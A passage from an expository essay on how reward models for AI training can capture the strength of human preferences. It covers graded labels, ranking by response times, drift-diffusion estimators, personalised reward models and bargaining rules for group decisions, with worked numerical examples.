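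Risk is the other case. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the good result scores 2, the mediocre one scores 1, and the risky action ends in catastrophe 5% of the time. If the catastrophe scores −10, the risky action averages 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4 and is the better choice. If it scores −30, the average is 0.4 and the safe action is better. The three results rank the same with either score, and annotators comparing them in pairs would probably reject the catastrophe every time.

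## Training reward models on signals of strength

Developers can train a reward model on the strength of preferences by asking annotators to price every improvement. They can also ask for a rougher judgement, such as "much better" or "slightly better", or use information that annotators provide without being asked, such as how long they take to choose. In each case, developers need a rule that converts the signal into a change in the reward model's scores.

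### Graded labels

The simplest rule requires a larger gap in scores for a stronger label. Developers can subtract a margin *m* from the score difference *d* in the usual loss:

loss = −ln[1 / (1 + exp(−(*d* − *m*)))].

Suppose *m* is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". A score difference of 2 then gives a loss of 0.31 for a "slightly better" pair and 1.31 for a "much better" pair, so training pushes the scores of the "much better" pair further apart. But the developer chose the values 1 and 3, and the labels are not evidence that a "much better" preference is three times as strong as a "slightly better" one.

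Kaufmann and colleagues avoid this choice by using only the order of the labels. Their method, ResponseRank, ranks an annotator's comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest. Suppose an annotator clearly prefers one answer about medicine and slightly prefers one answer about grammar. Let *s*₁ be the score difference between the two medical answers and *s*₂ the difference between the two grammar answers, each counted in favour of the answer the annotator chose. ResponseRank puts an imaginary comparison with a difference of zero at the bottom of the ranking and applies the Plackett–Luce model, which gives this order a probability of

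exp(*s*₁) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + 1] × exp(*s*₂) / [exp(*s*₂) + 1].

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. It is 0.72 if *s*₁ is 2 and *s*₂ is 1, and 1.53 if *s*₁ is 1 and *s*₂ is 2. The Bradley–Terry loss for the two comparisons is 0.44 in both cases, because it depends only on which answers won. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so developers can mix graded and ungraded data.

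Ranking comparisons in this way gives the reward model information about which of two differences in utility is larger, as Suppes and Winet's appliance swaps were meant to do. It also connects the scores for different questions, which rankings of answers to one question can't do. Each ranking contains only one annotator's comparisons, so a person who calls everything "much better" can't distort the results. For the same reason, the rankings contain no information about which annotator cares more.

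Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a data set of 10,461 pairs of AI answers. Four people judged each pair and called their preference "clear" or "slight". To imitate an ordinary data set, the researchers trained on one randomly chosen judgement per pair. They then evaluated the reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that measures how well reward models recognise good answers.

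| Signal used to rank comparisons | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| "Clear" or "slight" | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

The graded labels raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41). One reason may be that a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different label, so their labels had no effect. The researchers also discarded ties, about a quarter of all judgements, although a tie is a sign of a weak preference.

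On new pairs from MultiPref, the graded labels seemed to help more, raising accuracy from 70.9% to 73.9%. But a Bradley–Terry model trained for two passes through the data instead of three reached 74.2%, and accuracy reached 72.2% even with random rankings. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from less overfitting rather than from information about strength.

Agreement produced a more convincing gain of 3 points. The agreement measure counts a clear vote as 1 and a slight vote as ½, subtracts opposing votes, and divides the total by four. With this signal, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's final score on about 30% fewer pairs. This did not save labour, because the signal needs four judgements per pair. Seventy pairs require 280 judgements, whereas the Bradley–Terry model used 100 judgements for 100 pairs. A fairer baseline would also have learned from all four judgements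 of each pair.

Agreement is also different from strength of preference, since annotators can unanimously prefer a response that is only trivially better. The benchmark can't reveal this problem because it tests whether a reward model picks the right answer, not whether its score differences are the right size.

### Fitting rewards to choices and times

Response times are cheaper to collect than extra judgements. In a drift-diffusion model where the drift equals the reward difference and the boundary is 1, the mean choice (with each choice coded as +1 or −1) divided by the mean decision time equals the reward difference.

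In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li and colleagues used the ratio to help a system learn preferences while choosing which question to ask next. *Preference Learning with Response Time* points out that their method assumes reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that their guarantee relies on many answers to the same question. Data sets for reward models rarely have such features or repeated answers.

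When each pair appears only once, there is no mean time to divide by. One solution is to train a second network to predict the mean time from the pair's features, but any error in that prediction carries over to the reward. Suppose the true reward difference is 1, so the mean choice and mean time are both 0.762. If the network predicts a time of 0.90, the estimated difference is 0.762 / 0.90 = 0.85, which is 15% too low.

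*Preference Learning with Response Time* reduces this error with a different loss:

loss = [*Y* − (*T* − *t*)*r*₀ − *rt*]².

Here *Y* is the choice, *T* is the observed time, *t* is the predicted mean time, and *r* is the reward difference to be learned. The remaining term, *r*₀, is a rough first estimate of the reward difference, perhaps from a Bradley–Terry model. If *r*₀ is 0.9 in the example, the best-fitting *r* is

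[0.76 + (0.90 − 0.76) × 0.9] / 0.90 = 0.98.

The prediction of 0.90 is still wrong, but the correction removes most of the error it causes. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in *t* and *r*₀, so it is small when both estimates are fairly good.

Response times help most when preferences are strong. For repeated comparisons of one pair with a reward difference of *d*, the variance of the estimate from choices alone is proportional to cosh²(*d*), where cosh(*d*) is the average of exp(*d*) and exp(−*d*). With response times included, it is proportional to *d*/tanh(*d*). For strong preferences, the variance therefore grows exponentially with *d* when only choices are used, but only linearly when response times are included. The table shows roughly how many comparisons are needed for a standard error of 10% under these formulas.

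| Log-odds | Choices alone | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 130 |
| 5 | 600 | 40 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 20 |

These figures assume that the drift-diffusion model is correct and that the observer knows the boundary. *Preference Learning with Response Time* uses only simulated response times, so its experiments do not test either assumption on people. One experiment used AI-generated images from the Pick-a-Pic data set, but an existing reward model and a simulated drift-diffusion process supplied the choices and times. The new loss recovered the rewards more accurately than learning from choices alone, as the theory predicts when the data come from the assumed model.

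### Averaging over anonymous people

The method also assumes that everyone has the same reward function. In the earlier example, 60% of people favour answer A by 2 units and 40% favour answer B by 5. If everyone has a boundary of 1, the drifts are 1 and −2.5, and their average is −0.4, in favour of B. But the mean choice is 0.06 and the mean decision time is 0.61, so their ratio is 0.10, in favour of A. Dividing one average by another doesn't give the average of the individual ratios, so adding response times this way doesn't solve the pooling problem.

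Echenique and colleagues solve it, under certain assumptions, by weighting each choice before averaging. Each person may be anonymous and choose only once. Their drifts can differ, but they must share the same boundary *b*. The estimate of the average drift is the mean of

*Y* × *w*(*T*),

where *w* depends on the boundary and gives fast choices more weight. The exact weight is a ratio of two infinite sums:

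*w*(*t*) = Σ(*c*²/*t* − 1) exp(−*c*²/2*t*) / Σ(±*c*) exp(−*c*²/2*t*).

In both sums, *c* takes the values *b*, 3*b*, 5*b* and so on, and the signs in the lower sum alternate, starting with plus. For fast choices, the weight is close to *b*/*t* − 1/*b*. The table gives the weights for a boundary of 1.

| Decision time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 9 |
| 0.2 s | 4 |
| 0.5 s | 1 |
| 1 s | 0.16 |
| 2 s | 0.004 |

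A single weighted choice is a very noisy estimate of one person's drift. But Echenique and colleagues prove that its expected value equals that person's drift, whatever its size, and that no other smooth weight has this property. The average over many people therefore approaches their average drift, which in the example is −0.4 and correctly favours B. Average drift represents average utility only if everyone has the same diffusion noise and turns utility into drift at the same rate.

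The large weights on fast choices make the method sensitive to timing errors. If a decision takes 0.2 seconds but the observer records 0.3, its weight falls from 4 to 2.3. An accidental click after 0.05 seconds would get a weight of 19. Echenique and colleagues correct for non-decision time when it is the same for everyone, but leave the case where it varies for future work.

### Estimating the common boundary

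The observer must also estimate *b*, the distance to the boundary, and can do so from the fastest responses. Very fast responses are rarer when the boundary is further away, and drift affects their frequency relatively little. Let *L*(*λ*) be the average of exp(−*λT*) over all responses. When *λ* is large, slow responses contribute almost nothing to this average. As *λ* grows, −ln *L*(*λ*) / √(2*λ*) therefore approaches *b*, even if people's drifts differ.

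It approaches *b* slowly, so Echenique and colleagues combine two values of *λ*:

estimate of *b* = [ln *L*(*λ*) − ln *L*(4*λ*)] / √(2*λ*).

Subtracting one logarithm from the other cancels the largest source of error. For example, if everyone is indifferent and has a boundary of 1, the simple formula gives 0.83 when *λ* is 8, while the combined formula gives 1.00.

In simulations with a shared boundary, the error of the weighted estimate kept falling as the sample grew to a million choices, or ten million when there were several features to learn, while estimates from choices alone stopped improving. In one simulation, drifts were spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.25, and the boundary was 1.25. Even an observer who knew the boundary would estimate the mean as 0.22 from choices alone, however many people took part. That bias is modest, but it would be larger in a population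 with stronger and more lopsided preferences.

A more serious problem is that people differ in caution. Echenique and colleagues prove that the simple boundary estimate then converges to the lowest boundary in the population, because the least cautious people supply nearly all the fastest responses. Suppose half the population has a boundary of 1 and a drift of 1 towards A, while the other half has a boundary of 2 and a drift of 2 towards B. If the observer uses a boundary of 1 for everyone, the less cautious half contributes the correct average of 1 towards A. But the more cautious half contributes only about 0.4 towards B instead of 2, because most of its choices are too slow to get much weight. The estimated average drift is therefore about 0.3 towards A, while the true average is 0.5 towards B.

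This example is plausible, since the most cautious person in von Krause and colleagues' word-sorting study had a boundary four times as far away as the least cautious person's. The method is approximately right if boundaries differ only a little. Echenique and colleagues also suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, such as people who used the same interface, but this would not correct for differences in caution within a group.

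### Ranking by speed within a group

ResponseRank makes much weaker assumptions about response times. It ranks an annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and uses the same loss as for graded labels. This requires only that faster choices reflect stronger preferences within each ranked group. Developers can narrow the groups, for instance by ranking an annotator's choices between short answers separately from those between long ones.

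To test whether this recovers strength of preference and not just order, Kaufmann and colleagues introduce the Pearson Distance Correlation. It is the correlation, across randomly chosen pairs of options, between the absolute true utility difference and the absolute predicted difference. A value of 1 means that the predicted differences have the right relative sizes, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship to the true ones. Since the measure ignores the direction of each difference, it has to accompany an ordinary measure of accuracy. If the true utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 1 and 10, predictions of 10, 9 and 0 have a correlation of 1 even though every preference is backwards. Predictions of 0, 9 and 10 rank the cities correctly but have a correlation of −0.3 across the three pairs.

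Kaufmann and colleagues trained small networks on 50 simulated comparisons, divided among five simulated annotators who worked at very different speeds. The table gives the average Pearson Distance Correlation over 100 runs.

| How the simulation produced choices and times | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank within annotators | ResponseRank across annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
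| Bradley–Terry choices, separate noisy times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

ResponseRank did better than the Bradley–Terry model in every case, and matched its results with 61% to 83% of the data. Ranking everyone's times together was worse than ignoring times. When the simulated annotators worked at the same speed, ranking their times together did about as well as ranking each annotator's times separately. Grouping times by annotator therefore helps when people differ in speed, and does little harm otherwise.

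Assuming an exact formula for response times was riskier. In the noise-free simulation, a method that used the correct formula scored 0.70 when annotators were equally fast but only 0.23 when their speeds differed.

The drift-diffusion simulation is the most realistic of the three, and it showed the smallest gain. Even so, it only partly captured caution. The researchers made some annotators slower by multiplying their response times, which left their choices unchanged, but a more cautious person, with a more distant boundary, would also choose more consistently. Grouping by annotator also can't help when one pair is easier to judge than another, as with the spelling error and the dangerous medical advice.

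### Tests with real response times

Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices made by 98 people. Each person chose about 140 times between a smaller payment today and $10 after a delay of up to a year. The researchers drew samples of up to 5,000 choices, ignoring who had made each one, and estimated how much weight people gave on average to extra money and to delay.

The cosine similarity between an estimate and the target is 1 when their weights point in the same direction, meaning that they imply the same trade-off between money and delay. The weighted response-time method reached about 0.998, which is about 4 degrees from the target, and the Bradley–Terry model levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, which is 6 to 7 degrees away.

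This shows that real response times can improve an estimate of the average trade-off, but it is weak evidence that they measure strength of preference. Doubling all the weights would leave the cosine similarity unchanged. The target was also an average of separate Bradley–Terry estimates for each participant, with a penalty that kept the estimates finite for anyone whose choices fitted one rule perfectly. People who chose more consistently had larger estimated weights and therefore more influence on the average. The target thus depended on the same assumptions about consistency that response times are supposed to replace.

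Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used real response times to predict the choices of new people. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on other people's choices, then gave it a few examples from the new people without further training. The data came from 42 people choosing between gambles that would give them one of two foods. With 16 examples, the network predicted 70.5% of the new people's choices correctly when it had response times and 63.1% when it did not. With four examples, the figures were 60.5% and 58.1%.

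The paper also argues that a transformer cannot adapt correctly to every new person from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. The proof applies to a simplified transformer that must recover preferences with a fixed linear calculation. It doesn't show that choices lack the necessary information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they lack only the noise scale. The better predictions are useful evidence that response times help, but they are predictions of which gamble a person chooses, not how strongly they prefer it.

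The test closest to AI training had the worst result. MultiPref records how long annotators spent on each pair of AI answers. Kaufmann and colleagues used these times to rank comparisons within groups that shared an annotator and had answers of similar length. A reward model trained on these rankings scored 47.2% on RewardBench 2, compared with 52.6% for the Bradley–Terry model. Random rankings scored 47.7%, so ranking by the recorded times was no better than ranking at random.

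The problem may be how the times were recorded, not response times in general. Annotators also had to rate the answers' helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and justify their preferences, and the recorded time included all of this. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest trying data sets with simpler instructions. But even if annotators only had to choose, reading time could hide the differences in decision time.

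## Reward models for individual people

A reward model trained on pooled choices gives everyone the same scores, even if one person wants long answers and another wants short ones. A personalised reward model scores answers differently for each person. Researchers build these models to predict people's choices and adapt AI systems to each user, but each person's scores also look a lot like their utility function.

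Training a whole network for each person would take far more comparisons than most people will make. The two main designs therefore share most of the network between people and learn only a few numbers about each person.

### A hidden vector inferred from a few choices

The latent-variable design comes from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. It works in three steps:

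1. A person compares a few pairs of answers, between two and eight in the language-model version.
2. A network called an encoder converts these comparisons into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, *z*. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean.
3. A second network receives an answer *x* together with a draw of *z*, and outputs a score *r*(*x*, *z*).

The Bradley–Terry model then applies to that person:

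log-odds of *x* over *y* = *r*(*x*, *z*) − *r*(*y*, *z*).

Training adjusts both networks to make each person's choices as probable as possible. It also penalises differences between each person's distribution of *z* and a common starting distribution, so the encoder infers unusual preferences only when the comparisons provide evidence for them.

### Weights on shared features

In the factorised design, everyone's scores are built from the same features, and people differ only in how much weight they put on each:

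*rᵢ*(*x*) = *wᵢ*₁*φ*₁(*x*) + *wᵢ*₂*φ*₂(*x*) + … + *wᵢJφJ*(*x*).

Here *φ*₁(*x*) might measure how detailed an answer is, and *wᵢ*₁ how much person *i* likes detail. A negative weight means they dislike it. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proposed this design independently. A network learns the features from many people's comparisons, so nobody has to specify them. For a new person, the features stay fixed and only the weights need fitting, by ordinary logistic regression. Shenfeld and colleagues choose each question by finding the pair of answers whose score difference is most uncertain, and need only 10 to 20 questions per person.

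*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines the two designs. An encoder produces a distribution for each person, and the weights depend on how close this distribution is to each of several shared distributions. The weights are nonnegative and add up to one.

Either design could in principle produce a person's cardinal utility function. If someone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same noise for every pair, and the network has learned them correctly, the scores are that person's utilities divided by their noise scale *k*. In practice, a few comparisons can't determine scores for every possible answer, so the model infers most of the function from other people's choices. If everyone in training who made the same first four choices as a newcomer went on to choose very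 consistently, a latent-variable model will give the newcomer large score differences too, before the newcomer has shown any consistency.

### Why the data must show who made each choice

Both designs need several comparisons known to come from the same person. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so single comparisons from anonymous people can't distinguish two opposed camps from a complete mixture of tastes.

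Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, credit Chidambaram and colleagues with the general result that binary choices alone don't identify hidden types of annotator. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* concludes that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Rankings would help here, because B comes first in a third of them in the mixed population and never in the divided one. But two comparisons from each person, A with B and B with C, would also be enough. In the divided population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the mixed population only a third of those who prefer A to B do.

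A 50–50 split on one pair of answers can mean that everyone wavers, that half firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or that everyone considers them tied and picks one because the form requires it. Saravanan and colleagues prove that lasting disagreement equals twice the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. If everyone wavers, both rates are 50%, so lasting disagreement is 0. If there are two firm camps, different people disagree 50% of the time but never contradict themselves, so it is 1. Forced choices between tied answers can't be distinguished from wavering unless annotators are allowed to abstain.

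With stronger assumptions, anonymous data can sometimes reveal each type's preferences. If there are exactly two types and each follows the Bradley–Terry model, the two sets of scores and the share of each type amount to 2*n* − 1 unknowns for *n* options. Four options provide six frequencies for seven unknowns, but five provide ten for nine. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) shows that such models are identifiable except for a negligible set of scores. Fang and colleagues cite an explicit construction of an exception by Zhao and Xia. It is not known whether real annotators fall into exactly two types.

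This affects how developers should divide a fixed number of comparisons among people. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error in the population, and this limit is tightest when each comparison comes from a newly drawn person. But if nobody contributed more than one comparison, the data would in effect be anonymous and could not be used to personalise the model.

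### What the length of a weight vector measures

Suppose a factorised model has two features, detail and warmth. Ann, Ben and Cleo all value a unit of warmth a third more than a unit of detail, but they differ in how much they care about the two features and in how noisily they choose. The length of a person's weight vector is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

| Person | True weights (detail, warmth) | Noise scale | Fitted weights | Fitted length | Rescaled to length 1 |
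|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.2, 1.6 | 1 | 1.2, 1.6 | 2 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Ben | 2.4, 3.2 | 2 | 1.2, 1.6 | 2 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Cleo | 1.2, 1.6 | 2 | 0.6, 0.8 | 1 | 0.6, 0.8 |

Ben cares twice as much as Ann, but their fitted weights are identical. Cleo cares as much as Ann, but her vector is half as long because she chooses less consistently. She picks an answer with one extra unit of detail 65% of the time, compared with 77% for Ann and Ben. The length of a person's vector therefore measures the intensity of their preferences divided by noise, as log-odds do.

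Rescaling every vector to length 1 prevents Cleo's inconsistency from counting against her, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care. The rescaled vectors show only how each person trades off detail against warmth.

The length of a person's weight vector also depends on the units of the features. Suppose one person has weights of 2 for detail and 0 for a second feature, and another person has 0 and 2. If the network had learned a detail feature half as large, the first person's weight for it would be 4, making their vector twice as long as the other person's, but every score would be the same. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that the features can be mixed in endless ways if the weights change to compensate. They penalise large weights to keep training stable, which sets the units only by convention. Comparing people's score differences on a fixed set of answers is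 safer, although the result depends on which answers are in the set.

Requiring weights to add up to one, as Lee and colleagues do, can make carelessness look like mixed feelings. Suppose the shared features are "likes detail" and its exact opposite. Weights of ¾ and ¼ then produce score differences half as large as weights of 1 and 0. Someone who loves detail but chooses carelessly could therefore be assigned weights closer to ¾ and ¼.

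### When a person has made few comparisons

With only a few choices, the best-fitting weights are often extreme or even infinite, so developers add a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues pull a new person's weights towards zero. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) instead write each person's weights as the population's weights plus a personal deviation, and pull the deviation towards zero.

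For example, a person might pick the more detailed answer 80% of the time when two answers differ only by one unit of detail, and the colder answer 80% of the time when they differ only by one unit of warmth. Without a penalty, the person's weights would be 1.39 for detail and −1.39 for warmth. In this example, the average person's weights are 0 for detail and 1 for warmth, and the penalty is half the squared distance between the person's weights and either zero or the average weights.

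| Comparisons per feature | Pulled towards zero | Pulled towards the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.68, −0.68 | 0.68, −0.22 |
| 50 | 1.24, −1.24 | 1.24, −1.14 |
| 500 | 1.37, −1.37 | 1.37, −1.36 |

In the middle column, this person's preferences look half as strong after ten comparisons in total as they do after a thousand. In the last column, the person hardly seems to mind warmth, although they dislike it as much as they like detail. If a system added up scores across users, people who had answered more questions would have more influence, at least under the first penalty.

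Pulling a person's estimated weights toward the population's makes sense for predicting choices. Eldagla and colleagues found that fitting personal weights to five comparisons from a new person made predictions 1.2 percentage points less accurate than using the population's weights. But a cautious estimate can be mistaken for a mild preference.

Lee and colleagues also shrink the predicted preference itself. If the shared features give score differences with a weighted mean of *m* and a weighted variance of *s*², their log-odds are

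*m* / √(1 + π*s*²/8).

Suppose a person puts equal weight on two features, one favouring an answer by 3 and the other opposing it by 1. The mean is 1 and the variance is 4, so the log-odds fall from 1 to 0.62, and the predicted frequency of choosing that answer falls from 73% to 65%. The person may still have a strong overall preference.

### Putting everyone's scores on one scale

Poddar and colleagues found that different values of *z* produced rewards of very different sizes, which made it hard to train one system for everyone. They attribute this to binary comparisons lacking information about scale. For example, they say, rewards of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0. But the difference is 50 in both cases, so this example shows that the zero point is arbitrary, not the scale. The scale problem appears when a person always chooses the same way, because differences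 of 10 and 50 then fit the choices almost equally well.

They solve this by replacing each reward with a probability. The trained model already predicts how likely a person is to choose any option over any other, so an option's new score is the average probability that the person would choose it over each of a sample of alternatives. This score, which lies between 0 and 1, is the Borda count again, but for one person.

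Suppose a person's original scores for three answers are 0, 1 and 3. Comparing each answer with the other two gives new scores of 0.16, 0.43 and 0.92. For someone whose original scores are ten times larger, the new scores are 0.00, 0.50 and 1.00. For both people, the original gap between the top two answers was twice the gap between the bottom two, but the second person's new gaps are equal. The more consistent a person's choices are, the closer the method comes to replacing their utilities with a ranking.

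So the rescaling bounds the numbers but doesn't recover how strongly people prefer things. It did improve training, which was what Poddar and colleagues needed. In a simulated maze, it worked better than dividing each person's rewards by their mean, which failed badly, or by the largest reward.

### How well the models predict choices

Personalised models do very well on simulated people who disagree sharply. The first two rows of the table come from Poddar and colleagues and the rest from Lee and colleagues. "Pets" is an artificial data set about favourite animals, and UltraFeedback contains AI answers rated on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

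| Data set | People | One model for everyone | Latent-variable | Variational factorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs | Simulated | 63.3% | 100% | – |
| UltraFeedback, two users | Simulated | 49.8% | 74.8% | – |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse version | Simulated | 90.4% | 86.6% | 95.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Real | 60.9% | 57.7% | 62.9% |
| PRISM | Real | 60.1% | 59.2% | 61.8% |

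With real people, the best personalised model gains about two points, and the latent-variable model does worse than a model with no personalisation. The large gain on UltraFeedback is partly due to how Poddar and colleagues built the test, because they removed the pairs on which their simulated users agreed. When Barreto and colleagues tried to reproduce a four-user version of that test, the two designs tied at about 61.5%.

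Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three data sets and also found that the results depended on how much people disagreed. Methods differed by up to 36% when simulated users strongly disagreed, but on summaries judged by five real annotators, all but one performed about equally well. A separate reward model for each person was a strong baseline, and the best method beat it by at most 6%. The best method, which shares information between people, only partly captured the preferences of a simulated user who usually disagreed with the majority, while a separate model for that user captured them well.

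Eldagla and colleagues are even more pessimistic. On PRISM and on Community Alignment, a data set from five countries, the personal part of the weights did not reliably improve predictions. The Community Alignment users had a median of 225 comparisons each, and removing the penalty on personal deviations made no difference. When the researchers added an artificial individual preference to the PRISM data, the method detected it and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so it would probably have detected a strong real preference but might have missed a weak one. They also report that a bug in data preparation affected the published accuracies of LoRe, an earlier factorised method, so comparisons that rely on those figures should be treated with caution.

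Reward models may be able to predict individual preferences more accurately than they do now. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model tested stayed below 76% accuracy in every subject area. But nobody knows how high accuracy could go, because real people contradict themselves. Dong and colleagues note that simulated users are perfectly consistent by construction, while the consistency of the real annotators in their data is unknown.

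### Why accuracy does not validate intensity

A prediction counts as accurate if the chosen answer has the higher score. Multiplying all of a person's scores by ten doesn't change any prediction. A model could therefore predict Ann's, Ben's and Cleo's choices as accurately as possible and still be wrong about who cares most.

This also limits what we can conclude from the negative results. If one person's weights are exactly three times the population's, the personal deviation is large, but setting it to zero changes no prediction. Eldagla and colleagues' finding is therefore evidence against detectable differences in *what* people want, but not evidence that they all want it equally strongly.

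Barreto and colleagues' main simulation could not have tested intensity either, because the simulated users did not differ in intensity or consistency. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 features, with a weight of 1 or −1, and always chose the answer with the higher total, so all the weight vectors had the same length and the choices had no noise. After ten comparisons, the model predicted new users' choices correctly about 70% of the time, while two large language models did no better than chance.

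Calibration is a better test because it checks whether answers predicted to win 80% of the time actually do. Lee and colleagues' method reduced the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies on PRISM from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7. This is useful evidence about the size of score differences, but it averages over people. A prediction of 75% for everyone would look perfectly calibrated if half the people were certain to choose the predicted answer and the other half were indifferent. Even a model calibrated for every individual would measure only intensity divided by noise.

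To test whether a reward model's score differences reflect how strongly one person prefers things, researchers could ask which of two improvements the person would rather keep, as in Suppes and Winet's appliance swaps. If the model gives Ann a score difference of 2 for a corrected medical error and 0.5 for a friendlier tone, she should keep the correction and give up the friendlier tone. Enough such choices, on questions left out of training, would show whether the score differences are in the right order and their relative sizes are roughly right.

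Simulations could go further, since the true utilities are known. Researchers would have to vary how much the simulated people care separately from how noisily they choose, then score the recovered differences, for example with the Pearson Distance Correlation for each person. Eldagla and colleagues came close to this by checking whether each simulated user's recovered weights matched the planted ones, but they used cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on the length of the weight vectors. Comparing real people would still require an anchor, such as an outcome known to matter equally to all of them.

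## Which group decisions the estimates can support

A group choosing one option for everybody doesn't always need to compare the strength of different people's preferences. A majority vote between two options needs only each person's ranking. Other rules use intensity, but some need only the relative sizes of each person's own gains, which are much easier to infer from choices than comparisons between people.

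### Adding gains or bargaining over them

Suppose two business partners, Ana and Ben, have to agree on plan X or plan Y, and neither plan goes ahead if they disagree. Their choices give each partner a score for X, Y and no agreement. Compared with no agreement, X scores 3 points higher for Ana and 1 point higher for Ben, while Y scores 2 points higher for Ana and 3 points higher for Ben.

The utilitarian rule picks the plan with the highest total gain. X has a total gain of 4 and Y has 5, so the rule picks Y.

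The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, multiplies the gains instead. It picks the option with the largest product from those that leave nobody worse off than they would be without an agreement. Here the products are 3 for X and 6 for Y, so it also picks Y.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another solution in 1975. It gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain that person could get from any acceptable option, and makes that fraction as high as possible. With only two plans, equal fractions may be impossible, so a natural version picks the plan where the smaller of the two people's fractions is higher. The smaller fraction is Ben's one third under X and Ana's two thirds under Y, so this rule also picks Y.

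Now suppose that Ana had chosen more consistently, with a third of the noise. Her fitted scores would be three times as large, although she would care no more about either plan. The sum would switch to X, but the other two rules would not:

| Scores | Sum | Nash product | Smaller fraction (Kalai–Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Y (5 against 4) | Y (6 against 3) | Y (67% against 33%) |
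| Ana's scores tripled | X (10 against 9) | Y (18 against 9) | Y (67% against 33%) |
| Ana's score for Y cut to 0.8 | X (4 against 3.8) | X (3 against 2.4) | X (33% against 27%) |

Each person's fitted gain is their true gain divided by their noise scale *k*, so the product is

(Ana's gain / *k* of Ana) × (Ben's gain / *k* of Ben) = (Ana's gain × Ben's gain) / (*k* of Ana × *k* of Ben).

The denominator is the same for every plan, so it can't affect which product is largest. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, *k* divides both a person's gain and their maximum gain, so it cancels from the fraction. Neither bargaining solution therefore requires an estimate of the noise scale, as long as each person's noise scale is constant.

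The bargaining solutions don't treat consistency as intensity, because they ignore every difference in intensity between people. They would still pick Y if Ana's scores had tripled because she really cared three times as much, and a utilitarian would have good reason to object. Ignoring intensity seems reasonable for business partners who can each walk away, but much less attractive in cases like the Pell Grant, where a minority has far more at stake than everyone else.

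### What bargaining solutions still require

The last row of the table shows what happens when noise varies between options. Suppose Ana is distracted when she compares Y with no agreement, but not when she compares X with no agreement. If distraction makes her noise 2.5 times as large, her score for Y falls from 2 to 0.8, and she chooses Y over no agreement 69% of the time instead of 88%. All three rules now pick X. Dividing all of Ana's scores by one number can't correct this error, because only one of them is wrong. The same error arises without distraction if some pairs of options are harder to compare than others.

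An observer might notice the problem by asking Ana to compare X and Y directly. If she pays attention, her log-odds of choosing X over Y are 1. Adding the 0.8 for Y over no agreement gives 1.8, but the log-odds for X over no agreement are 3, so the log-odds around the loop don't sum to zero.

Unlike a sum, a bargaining solution also needs an accurate score for no agreement. If failing to agree is very bad for Ben, he will choose either plan over no agreement almost every time, and it will be hard to estimate the size of his gains from his choices. Suppose his gains are 3.5 for X and 5.5 for Y. With Ana's original gains of 3 and 2, the products are 10.5 and 11, so Y wins. But if Ben's gains are 5 and 7, the products are 15 and 14, and X wins. Ben prefers Y by 2 units in both cases, and he would choose X over no agreement 97% of the time in the first and 99% in the second. Distinguishing the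 two cases takes a lot of choices, and with fewer, a penalty on large scores could easily determine which plan wins.

For AI systems, it is often unclear which outcome counts as no agreement. It could be a refusal to answer, an older model's answer or having no system at all, and the gains from an agreement differ depending on which of these they are measured against.

If the partners can also agree on a lottery, such as tossing a coin between X and Y, their scores must reflect their attitudes to risk too. Choices between plans without a lottery don't reveal those attitudes.

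### Noise as the common unit

An older and bolder way to compare people is to use noise as the unit of comparison. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) borrowed the just noticeable difference from psychophysics. This is the smallest change that a person can detect reliably, usually meaning 75% of the time. Edgeworth proposed as a first principle that "just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". Under this principle, giving one person a pleasure three noticeable steps above zero is worth as much as giving three people a pleasure one step above zero.

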